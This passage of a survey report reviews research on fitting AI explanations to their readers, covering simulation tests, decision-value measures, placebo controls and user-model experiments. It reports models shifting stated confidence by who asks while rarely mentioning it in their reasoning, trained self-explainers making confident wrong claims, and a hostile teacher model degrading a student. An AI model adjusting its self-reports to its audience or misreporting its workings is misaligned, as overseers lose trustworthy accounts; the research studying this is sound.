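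Suppose the teacher may explain one of three questions and makes these predictions:

| Question | Confidence without help | Confidence with help | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The rule chooses B, whereas a teacher that helps wherever the student is weakest would choose C, where the explanation hardly makes a difference. In the experiments, ranking questions by expected utility also worked better than ranking them by either prediction alone.

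In the main test, the student answered 58% of questions correctly by itself and 63% when the teacher explained every one. When the teacher explained only 40% of the questions, chosen by expected utility, the student's accuracy reached 71%. Beyond some point, explaining more questions lowered accuracy because some of the teacher's explanations were wrong.

However, this teacher had the correct answers when it chose which questions to explain, so it could avoid some questions where its explanation would mislead the student. When it had to treat its own answers as correct, the gain from explaining 20% of the questions fell from as much as 7 percentage points to 2. With a much stronger teacher and a different student, the gain without the correct answers was up to 5 points (p = 0.02). The teacher's simulation of the student could also be improved, since a teacher given both the student's real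 confidence scores and the correct answers raised accuracy to 76% by explaining 20% of the questions.

Saha and colleagues then tested whether the teacher could adapt its explanations to the student. They gave it examples of human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones, and compared it with a teacher that had seen random human explanations. The student's accuracy rose by about 2 points, but in the test with the stronger teacher the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Explanations that corrected this student may be better explanations for any student, so even a clear gain wouldn't have proved that the teacher had adapted to this one.

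The benefit also extended to questions the teacher hadn't explained. After five rounds with two explained examples each, a student's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% when it saw the same number of examples without explanations. A hostile teacher could use the same predictions to lower the student's accuracy. When it explained the questions with the lowest expected utility, the student did no better than random guessing once 60% of the questions had been explained.

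The students in these experiments were language models, and their teachers could see their answers to the same question with and without help. A person who has read an explanation can't then answer as if they hadn't, so an explainer would have less evidence about a human reader.

### Judging what the reader knows

A chatbot often has to judge a reader's expertise from one question. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o exam questions as if users had asked them, and had it rate each user on a five-level scale from novice to expert or answer "unknown". They repeated every rating five times. On one set of questions, agreement between the ratings was 41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and 28% of the answers were "unknown". On an easier set, agreement was 31, and 83% were "unknown".

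The test measured consistency, because nobody had asked the questions and so there was no true level of expertise to compare with. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but a newer one would have the same problem, because a question often doesn't show how much the person asking it knows. Anyone can copy a sentence full of technical terms, and a doctoral student in computer science may be a novice in quantum physics. In such cases "unknown" is the most sensible reply, provided that the explainer then asks the person about their expertise.

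Cao and Huang's own system, PASSING, asks users questions and uses their replies to fill in a written record with five headings, such as what the user knows and how they make decisions. It learned what to ask by practising on simulated users, each of whom lacked some of the knowledge needed to understand the answer. After an average of 1.2 questions, its estimates of expertise were nearly three times as accurate as before.

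Another source of evidence is how people type. *ExPerT* (2026) predicts a user's expertise on a topic from the wording of each question and the user's keystrokes, then restructures the answer to match. SNAPE-PM also used typing speed, but as a sign of mental effort.

An explainer also has to anticipate the reader's reaction. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes testing this by giving a language model a question and an answer, then having it write what the user would say next. Ordinary benchmarks score only the answer, so a model can do well on them without anticipating how the user would react.

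### Changing the content as well as the wording

Even when a model is told who the reader is, it may make only superficial changes to its explanation. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended level identified it correctly for about 50% of the explanations, against 33% by chance. For explanations that the researchers had picked by hand from websites, the figure was 79%.

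The text did change with the intended level, as these averages for GPT-4 show:

| | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 54 | 46 | 35 |

The explanations became longer and used harder words, but most of their reading-ease scores fell between high-school and college level regardless of the intended reader. Raters also thought most of the explanations suited high-school readers.

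A second study asked readers about their own knowledge. It counted an explanation as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to the reader and connected it with something they already knew. Telling a high-school reader that Rayleigh scattering causes a third of the sky's blue at a certain "solar zenith angle" would not be informative, because the reader can't connect the new term to anything. For readers with a graduate degree in physics, only 19% of the questions had a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and written for their level. Joshi and colleagues used only explanations that earlier raters had placed at the intended level, so an explanation can seem written for physicists and still tell them nothing new. Across all readers, the hand-picked explanations were about 20% more informative, in relative terms, than GPT-4's.

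The hand-picked set covered only 40 questions, and the people who chose it knew which readers they were choosing for. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The second study's method has lasting value because it measures what each reader already knew instead of whether the text looks suitable.

Changing a model's internal activity may alter the content more than a prompt does. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, adapted explanations to groups such as game developers and philosophers. From answers in 11 online forums, they extracted statements about each group's style ("includes code snippets") and knowledge ("understands game development"). For each of a group's most important statements, they recorded the model's internal activity for the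 statement and for its negation, and took the difference. A weighted sum of these differences, $s$, then changed the activity $a$ at certain layers while the model wrote:

$$a' = a + \lambda s$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. The resulting explanations fitted their groups significantly better than those from prompting or from an earlier steering method. Fichtel and colleagues also found a trade-off, in which more specific explanations tended to be less factual, though they report that their method struck the best balance. Their human evaluation involved only nine experts, and the models were fairly small. The method also assumes that what people write on a forum shows how they would like to have things explained. Game developers who answer questions about games may still differ widely in what they know about DNA, one of the topics the model had to explain.

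### Describing the reader and describing itself

These experiments tested explanations of DNA, the sky and quiz questions. A language model that explains its own output is its own target model, so it has to rely on its own account of how it works. It needs that account to be accurate as well as its account of the reader, and being good at one doesn't make it good at the other. If its account of itself is wrong, a better account of the reader makes the explanation more effective at teaching something false. For example, a language model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode but give time at address as the reason. That explanation could be easy to understand and tell the applicant something they hadn't considered, but it would still be false.

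Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models can't explain their own answers because of how they generate text. When a user asks for an explanation, the model predicts new text, just as it did when it wrote the answer. It doesn't look up the parameters, training data or internal activity that produced the answer. Asking for the answer and the explanation together changes what the model writes, but doesn't give it access to its own workings. Sarkar calls the result an *exoplanation*, because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. He cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real. ChatGPT answered that they were, and the lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that did not exist.

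The argument shows that nothing guarantees a faithful explanation, but "cannot" is too strong. Most language models are transformers, which use the internal activity from earlier words in the conversation to write new ones. When a model explains an answer, it may therefore still have access to some trace of how it produced that answer. Experiments can test whether it uses that trace, and the studies Sarkar cites have mixed results. Several found that models misrepresented the reasons for their answers, while another found that a model's own list of important features performed about as well as LIME's.

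More recent evidence also gives reason for caution. In Choi and colleagues' study, the decoder often recovered more about the user from the model's internal activity than the model gave when asked. Zhong and colleagues found that a model's account of itself can depend on who is asking. They had Claude Sonnet 5 choose an action in an ethical dilemma and state its confidence that it would really act that way, varying only the user's identity. Stated confidence was on average 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known AI researchers than for ordinary users, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to her, and the difference was significant for 16.

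These shifts are small, and the study didn't compare the models' stated confidence with what they went on to do. A model might act differently for different users, in which case both answers could be accurate. But someone who read the model's reasoning would rarely have noticed the influence of the user's identity. In the main experiments on Claude, the reasoning mentioned it in less than 1% of trials. Zhong and colleagues also found that such mentions had become much rarer in most newer models, even though the shifts had not disappeared.

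Sarkar still thinks a model's comments on its own answers can be useful, as long as nobody mistakes them for a report of how the model works. They can help a user judge the answer, for example by giving arguments for and against it. For many purposes, this help is what the user wants. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and can check that without knowing how the model produced it. The refused applicant, however, wants to know what the model did.

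For such cases, a designer can take the facts from an inspective method and have the language model fit them to the reader. Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *KnowThyself*, built the first half of such a system. A user uploads a model and asks a question about it in ordinary language. One program chooses a suitable tool, such as a test for bias or a display of which words the model attends to, and a language model explains the result. The system is conversational but not agentic in the sense described above, because it doesn't estimate what the user already knows. Adding a user model would change which results it mentions and how it phrases them. The facts would still come from the tool, so someone else could check them by running it again.

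*Agentic Interpretability* suggests a remedy for cases where no such tool exists. It accepts that models have little insight into why they sometimes perform badly, and may not mention, for example, that they handle long documents poorly. The user and the model could instead investigate together. The user would propose new cases, and then compare what the model does in them with what the explanation led the user to expect.

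## Measuring whether an explanation was well chosen

Comparing a model's behavior with what its explanation led someone to expect is also a good way to measure the explanation. Researchers use four main kinds of measurement, only some of which can show that a user model helped.

| What researchers measure | How they measure it | Can it show a benefit from a user model? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Change the target model or its input, and check that the output changes as the explanation implies | No, because no user takes part |
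| The user's mental model | Ask the user to predict what the target model will do | Yes |
| The user's decisions | Compare decisions made with and without the explanation | Yes, if better beliefs would change the decision |
| Satisfaction or trust | Ask the user for ratings | Only that users like the explanation more |

In the loan example, "income" and "time at address" were both faithful explanations of the refusal. Time at address was the better choice only because of what the applicant already believed, which a faithfulness test doesn't measure. Once every candidate explanation has passed that test, only the user's predictions or decisions can show which one was well chosen.

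### Simulation tests

A simulation test measures how well people can predict the target model. It has four steps:

1. Show participants an input and the target model's output.
2. Show some of them an explanation of that output, and give the others none.
3. Change the input, and ask everyone what the target model will do now.
4. Run the target model on the new input and score the predictions.

A prediction is correct if it matches what the target model does, even when the model makes a mistake. The test input must differ from the one explained, because an explanation usually reveals the original output. A group that sees no explanation is also needed, because people can often guess what a model will do without one. The explanation's effect is the difference in simulation accuracy between the group that sees it and the group that doesn't.

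In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a version of this test in which the same people predicted first without an explanation and then with one. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. The 28 participants then predicted its answers to altered questions. Some alterations followed Paul Grice's rules of conversation, and language models wrote the others.

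| Change to the question | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word | Could a cheetah outrun a car, or a sports car? | 76% | 80% |
| Change a quantity | Do all birds fly, or some birds? | 82% | 84% |
| Add background | Is this animal a good pet, given that it is a wild tiger? | 76% | 82% |
| Deny an assumption | Would a president have visited Berlin if France had no king? | 36% | 40% |
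| Let a language model rewrite it | Various | 53% | 53% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. There was no separate control group, so some of both increases may come from participants having a second look at the question.

The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Explanations sometimes misled people who had already guessed correctly. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to conclude wrongly that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

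Hong and Roth also gave the test to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, so the apparent value of an explanation depended heavily on the reader. These gains are not directly comparable with the human ones because they cover explanations from three models instead of one. The language models could also decline to guess, so some of their improvement may come from guessing more often.

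### What the reader learns from the explanation

An explanation can also score well on a simulation test because it teaches the reader about the subject rather than the target model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared feature attributions with models' own reasoning. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

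| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 | 31 to 36 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in full | 9.9 to 16.9 | 36 to 37 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 | 21 to 26 |
| The attribution, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 | 31 |
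| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 | 10 |

A likely reason for these results is that GPT-5-mini never saw the passage. A quoted sentence might contain the answer to the second question, while the rewritten version tended to keep only what mattered for the first. Length can't explain the results, because the rewritten attributions were nearly as long as the step-by-step reasoning but gave about a tenth of the benefit.

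For one of the models, Llama-3-8B, the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, while a randomly chosen sentence raised it by 4.5. So the attribution method found useful sentences, though part of the benefit came from seeing any sentence at all. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models. Most of what GPT-5-mini learned from the reasoning was apparently about the passage, so a reader who had the passage would probably have gained less.

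### When an explanation helps one reader and hurts another

Tests on naturally occurring mistakes give the clearest evidence that an explanation's value depends on its reader. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to see what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two settings named "max" and "min", although they weren't the limits of its output. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, which someone who understood the mistake could have predicted.

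The researchers trained two language models to explain their own behaviour, using thousands of these investigations. They then asked five other models, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits would change that behaviour. These simulators read the original conversation with or without the target model's explanation.

The explanations didn't help any of the simulators before training. After training, they helped the weakest simulators and hurt the strongest. The trained models produced confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, but many were wrong.

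Suppose an explanation points to the right prediction 65% of the time. A reader who would otherwise be right 55% of the time gains 10 percentage points by following it, while one who would otherwise be right 80% of the time loses 15. The explanation is equally faithful in both cases. An average over the two readers would show a loss of 2.5 points and hide the first reader's gain. A rational explainer that could tell the readers apart would give the explanation to the first and say nothing to the second.

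This result supports fitting explanations to the reader's ability, but it doesn't show that the explainer should track particular beliefs. The pattern could also change if the explanations were more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues note that weak simulators may fail to use a mostly correct explanation, so strong readers might then benefit more.

Models' explanations look better on other tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model it evaluated, self-explanations helped another model predict that model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference. In the earlier work, models explained classifications of structured data, such as medical records, while Karvonen and colleagues used odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

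### The value of an explanation for a decision

A simulation test treats predicting the model as the goal, but a doctor or loan officer usually wants to make a better decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* measures this by first calculating how well an ideal reader could do. This reader knows exactly how the available information relates to the truth and always chooses the best action. With information $V$, the ideal reader's expected score is

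$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \mid v}\big[u(a, s)\big]\Big]$$

Here $v$ is what the reader sees in a particular case, $s$ is the unknown truth, $a$ is an action, and $u(a,s)$ is the score for taking that action when $s$ is true. For each $v$, the reader works out how likely each value of $s$ is and picks the action with the highest expected score. The formula averages that score over all cases. $R_\varnothing$ is the best expected score without any information about the particular case.

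Suppose a bank's model flags payments as suspicious, and half of the flagged payments are fraudulent. A clerk decides whether to block each one and scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The payment's file shows whether the delivery address is new, and it is new for 80% of the fraudulent payments and 20% of the legitimate ones. Nothing else in the file helps the clerk tell them apart.

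An ideal reader scores 0.50 without the file and 0.80 with it, by blocking every payment with a new address. If the model adds an explanation of whether a new address contributed to the flag, the ideal reader still scores 0.80, because the explanation only repeats information in the file.

The paper proves that this holds in general. If an explanation depends only on the inputs and the model's prediction, and the reader already has both, it can't raise an ideal reader's score. The ideal reader could have worked out anything the explanation reveals. The result doesn't apply if the reader lacks some of the inputs, as GPT-5-mini did when it couldn't see the Wikipedia passage.

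A real clerk may be hurried and notice only half of the new addresses. Suppose they block a payment only when they notice one. They then block 40% of the fraudulent payments and approve 90% of the legitimate ones, for an average score of 0.65. The explanation points out the addresses they miss, which raises their score to 0.80. It doesn't improve the score of a careful clerk who already notices every new address.

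The paper defines three measures of value, which give these results for the two clerks:

| Measure | Calculation | Hurried clerk | Careful clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most that information about the case could add | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Human-complementary value: what the person's own decisions leave unused | $R_X - R_H$ | 0.15 | 0 |
| Behavioural value: the actual improvement | $B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$ | 0.15 | 0 |

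$R_X$ is the ideal reader's score with the inputs, and $R_H$ is the same reader's score when they see only the person's decisions made without the explanation. $B$ is the person's own average score. The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation and reader. The human-complementary value depends on the reader and gives a designer some of the information that a user model should contain.

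The paper considers another way to fall short of the ideal besides overlooking information. A person may have accurate beliefs but not always act on them, like the erratic tourist in the mushroom game. An explanation can help this person judge when to trust the model's prediction.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes how she and her co-authors would use the three measures. Researchers should first check that the theoretic value is high, then that people's own decisions leave room for improvement, and only then test the explanation on people. If they skip the first two checks and find no improvement, they can't easily tell whether the explanation was poor or the task left nothing to explain.

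The paper applied the measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and various explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgments had missed, so the researchers could have predicted this failure from a small pilot. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, and explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

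These calculations need a defined decision and a record of the right answers. They become unreliable for text and images, because almost every case is unique and an ideal reader could memorise the answers. The paper groups similar cases to address this, so its estimates depend partly on the grouping.

### Why confidence and satisfaction are poor substitutes

Asking users whether they understood an explanation is much easier than testing their predictions or decisions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared people's opinions with their results. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as soon as possible. Each of 100 participants saw 16 game situations, each with an explanation of the agent's behaviour,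 and chose the goal they thought the agent had.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Correct when "very confident" | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Chart and description of expected rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that mattered most | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

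People rated the video and the description of the next action almost equally, though the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. People's confidence in their answers somewhat predicted whether they were correct with the video, but not with the other explanations. With the map, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and about 24% of those were correct, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

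The study had no group without explanations. This hardly matters for accuracy, because the researchers combined every game situation with every goal, so people couldn't work out the answer from the situation alone. But the study can't show whether the explanations caused the overconfidence, because people might have been just as confident after seeing only a picture of the game.

### Placebo explanations

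Even a well-designed control group without explanations may be too weak a comparison. People who receive an explanation also spend more time on the case and get the impression that the system is trying to help. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any coherent explanation will therefore make users more satisfied. They recommend comparing new explanations with placebos, which sound like explanations but contain no new information.

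One experiment tested explanations with chess puzzles. During practice, a program recommended a move whenever the player chose a wrong one. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third received a useful reason, such as that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. Players then solved new puzzles without help and scored higher for using fewer moves and less time.

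| Group | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Useful explanations led to significantly higher test scores than placebos (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher scores than no explanation. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly among the three groups, so a study that relied on ratings would have missed the benefit over placebos. The experiment also didn't confirm that placebos please people more than no explanation does. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that players found the explanations annoying because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The analysis left out 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were incomplete, very slow or full of mistakes, which makes all the comparisons less certain.

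The hotel review experiment gives a stronger reason to use placebos. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random highlights for comparison, the whole improvement would have looked like a benefit of knowing the model's reasons.

### A fair test of a user model

Comparing an explanation with a placebo can show that its content matters, but not that the explainer needed to know anything about the user, because a good explanation written for everyone should also beat a placebo. To test whether a user model helps, researchers need a control group that receives equally informative explanations fitted to someone else.

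Such a test would first measure what each participant believes about the target model, for example by having them predict its output in several cases. The explainer would then choose an explanation for each participant from one fixed set of faithful explanations, all of the same length and format. Half of the participants would receive the explanation chosen for them, and the rest would receive one chosen for someone with different beliefs. Everyone would then take the same simulation test on new cases.

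Each explanation should appear equally often in both groups, so that the only difference is who receives it. Participants shouldn't know which group they are in, so that knowing an explanation was chosen for them doesn't affect their answers. The explanations should also be equally long, because people tend to favour longer ones. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.46 between an explanation's word count and people's ratings of it.

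The loan example shows what this control can and can't measure. Suppose Ann has the beliefs in the original table, and Ben has the same beliefs except that he is much less likely to know that income counted. Naming income improves Ann's score by 0.02 and Ben's by 0.28, while naming time at address improves each score by 0.18.

| How the explainer chooses | Ann hears | Ben hears | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
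| For each applicant | Time at address | Income | 0.23 |
| For the other applicant | Income | Time at address | 0.10 |
| By contribution alone | Income | Income | 0.15 |
| One explanation that works best for both | Time at address | Time at address | 0.18 |

Fitted explanations beat mismatched ones by 0.13, which shows that the user model captured a real difference between Ann and Ben. They beat the best single explanation by only 0.05. This smaller figure should decide whether the user model is worth building, because no bank would deliberately give applicants each other's explanations. A complete test therefore needs a group that receives the best single explanation as well as the mismatched group.

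### Language models as substitutes for users

A test with this many groups needs a lot of participants, so researchers increasingly use language models instead of people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* did this in one demonstration, where a language model judged whether another model had learned from toxic comments.

Simulated users can show which of two explanations is better even when their scores don't match people's. Suppose people score 60% with one explanation and 70% with the other, while simulated users score 75% and 82%. The simulated scores are too high by 15 and 12 points, but the order is still right. It will be right as long as the two errors differ by less than the real gap, which is 10 points here. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) develops conditions of this kind and compares 14 models with the results of five human studies. Agreement with people varied by model and by task,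 so researchers can't assume a simulator that worked in one study will work in another.

Simulated users may also ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that language models could often predict a classifier's output when they knew only the names of the possible classes. Adding examples or explanations frequently left their predictions unchanged. High simulation accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was good, though the models may still use explanations in some cases. The existing ConSim test replaces the class names with meaningless labels, so the simulator has to rely on the explanation.

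Evidence from other tasks also suggests caution about simulating people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) had AI agents carry out tasks with either simulated users or people in the United States. With people, the agents succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where they never succeeded with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where their success rate with simulated users was 60%. In Hong and Roth's yes-or-no test, the language model's predictions matched those of human participants only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random answers.

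Researchers can check simulated users against people, but some common checks don't measure whether the two learn equally from an explanation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes studies in which raters try to tell a model's responses from a person's, or judge whether the model's behaviour is believable. A simulated user could pass both checks and still learn far more from an explanation than a person would.

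Simulated users are an especially doubtful way to test user models, because they may be too similar to one another. In the study of recommender systems, human raters disagreed with each other much more than language models did. If simulated users have similar beliefs, one explanation will suit nearly all of them, and a user model will seem unnecessary. Researchers can give each simulated user different beliefs, but then the result depends on how well those beliefs match real people's.

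A test can also be too easy if it scores explanations with the same simulated user that the explainer used to choose them. The explainer will then pick whatever scores well with that simulator, and its explanations will pass whether or not people would learn anything from them. For example, scores from the simulated user built from ResNet-50 did not indicate what people would predict when the classifier was wrong.

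## Experiments that compare selection with and without a user model

Several experiments have given some people explanations chosen with a user model and others explanations chosen without one. None included both control groups that a fair test needs. The user models also differed widely. Some predicted what people would do, some recorded which format they liked, and others only put them in a category.

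### A tutor for the power plant

Matarese and colleagues compared the two kinds of selection most directly, with the power plant simulation described at the start of this report. The agent acted as a tutor that people could ask what it would do next and why. This invented decision tree shows how its classical and partner-aware rules differ:

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the core pressure above 130? | Lower the safety rods | Go to test 2 |
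| 2. Are the safety rods down? | Raise the safety rods | Go to test 3 |
| 3. Is the water level 25 or lower? | Add water | Lower the regulatory rods |

Suppose the pressure is 110, the safety rods are up and the water level is 20, so the tutor recommends adding water. The classical tutor cites the test nearest the top that it hasn't used yet, so it says the pressure is not above 130. If the user chose to lower the regulatory rods, that action and the recommended one separate at test 3, so the partner-aware tutor says the water level is 25 or lower. Both reasons are true, but only the water level shows the user why their choice was wrong. If the user wanted to lower the safety rods instead, the actions would separate at test 1, and both tutors would mention the pressure.

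The experiment had 55 participants. A computer tutored 22 of them and a humanoid robot tutored another 22, with each group divided between the two rules. The remaining 11 had no tutor. Everyone spent 30 minutes working out the plant's rules and goals, ran it for another 10 minutes, and then took a test.

The two rules led to different explanations. On the computer, temperature and pressure made up half of the classical tutor's reasons but only 21% of the partner-aware tutor's. Test scores still didn't differ between the rules with either the computer or the robot. People using the computer decided faster with partner-aware explanations and so performed more actions during training (p = 0.039). According to the paper's discussion, they also produced more energy, but the results section reports no such difference in the final 10 minutes. With the robot, behaviour didn't differ between the rules.

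Participants could also change their minds after hearing the tutor's advice. With partner-aware explanations, they gave up their own choice and followed the robot in 65% of the steps where they had asked why, compared with 47% for the computer (p = 0.038). This result compares a robot with a computer, so it doesn't show whether the way explanations were chosen had an effect. The computer sessions also took place in Germany and the robot sessions in Italy. *XAI in HRI* (Matarese, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers this line of work, likewise reports no difference between classical and partner-aware explanations.

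The people without a tutor scored significantly higher on the test than three of the four tutored groups. They tried more actions and damaged the plant more often, and Matarese and colleagues think this exploration taught them more. If people rely on a tutor's advice instead of exploring, the tutor's reasons for it may matter little. The study also had only about 11 people in each group. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference was as large as 1.25 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

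### Predicting a common mistake

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea with 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, rarely exercises and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, but a model trained on other people's unaided choices predicts that most people would pick resistance training. The AI therefore explains that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A conventional explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle and that Natalie can do it indoors.

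To find what to mention, the system compares the two exercises on each consideration:

$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - w \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

Here $g(x, y)$ lists how well exercise $y$ suits character $x$ in intensity, goals and preferences, and $w$ lists how much each consideration matters, as learned from an expert. The symbol $\circ$ multiplies the two lists item by item. The explanation covers only the considerations for which $\Delta$ isn't zero. If pilates scored 2 for flexibility and 1 for muscle, and resistance training scored 0 and 2, the explanation would mention both flexibility and muscle. If the two exercises had the same score for intensity, the explanation would leave intensity out.

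Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and then another five alone. The table shows how well they did on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help in the middle questions | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Conventional explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
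| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the conventional explanation, by about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.35, p = 0.02). But these two explanations differ in format and length as well as in their use of a user model. The group with random contrasts is a better comparison, because its explanations differed only in the foil. Scores were 6 points higher with the predicted foil than with the random one, though this difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice for the character, which would have made the difference smaller.

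The system used one prediction of what people in general would choose as the foil. Each participant's own choice is in principle a better foil, but using it led to no more learning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants whose own choice was the foil saw the explanation only after choosing, and they got a conventional explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. They also felt less competent and less in control than people who saw the predicted foil.

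The benefit appeared only after the AI's help stopped. During the 14 middle questions, people were right 58% of the time with conventional explanations and 56% with predicted contrasts. The AI was wrong on 4 of these questions, and both groups accepted its wrong suggestions 58% of the time. In these cases, the foil was an even worse exercise than the AI's suggestion, so the contrast made a bad suggestion look good.

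### Keeping the words that readers consider relevant

A user model can also represent which reasons people consider relevant. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model for people judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model predicted each review's sentiment, and LIME highlighted the 10 words that most influenced the prediction. A second model then predicted which of these words the reader would consider relevant, and the system greyed out the others.

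This favours reasons the reader already accepts, so a loan applicant would hear about income. That is nearly the opposite of the rational choice in the loan example. Lai and colleagues call this goal *relevance*. They suggest a different goal, *abnormality*, for people who want to find a model's faults or learn something new from it, but they tested only relevance.

In the first study, 118 people saw either unfiltered highlights or highlights filtered by a model of their own opinions. To train these models, some participants listed important words in 10 sample reviews, and others marked which of the AI's highlighted words they agreed with. Everyone then judged the same 20 reviews, half of which the AI had misclassified. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.09), and it was lowest for people who had listed their own words. They had listed only 11 different words on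 average, mostly positive ones, so their models had little training data and often greyed out useful words such as "best". Both filtered groups still rated the AI as more useful than the unfiltered group did.

The second study, with 161 people, used one shared model based on the majority opinion of participants in the first study. The table shows the results for people who saw newly sampled reviews. The first two rows follow from the accuracy and reliance figures that Lai and colleagues report.

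| | All highlights | Filtered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 55.6% | 68.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |

The overall improvement was statistically significant, but it depends on a test in which the AI was wrong half the time. The AI was normally right about 85% of the time. At that rate, the same effects would raise people's accuracy by only about 3 points, from 88% to 91%.

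The shared model also made no significant difference for other participants, who saw the original 20 reviews. The disappointing results in the first study may therefore have come from the choice of reviews. Neither study tested the individual models on new reviews, so they don't show whether individual models are better or worse than a shared one.

The filter may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the reader's beliefs. It greyed out words like "this" and "to", which give no information about a film. In reviews that the AI got wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer rose from 36% to 44%. The filter added the panel's knowledge of film reviews to the explanation, which could help any reader, whatever they believed about the AI.

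### Choosing a format in a simulated car

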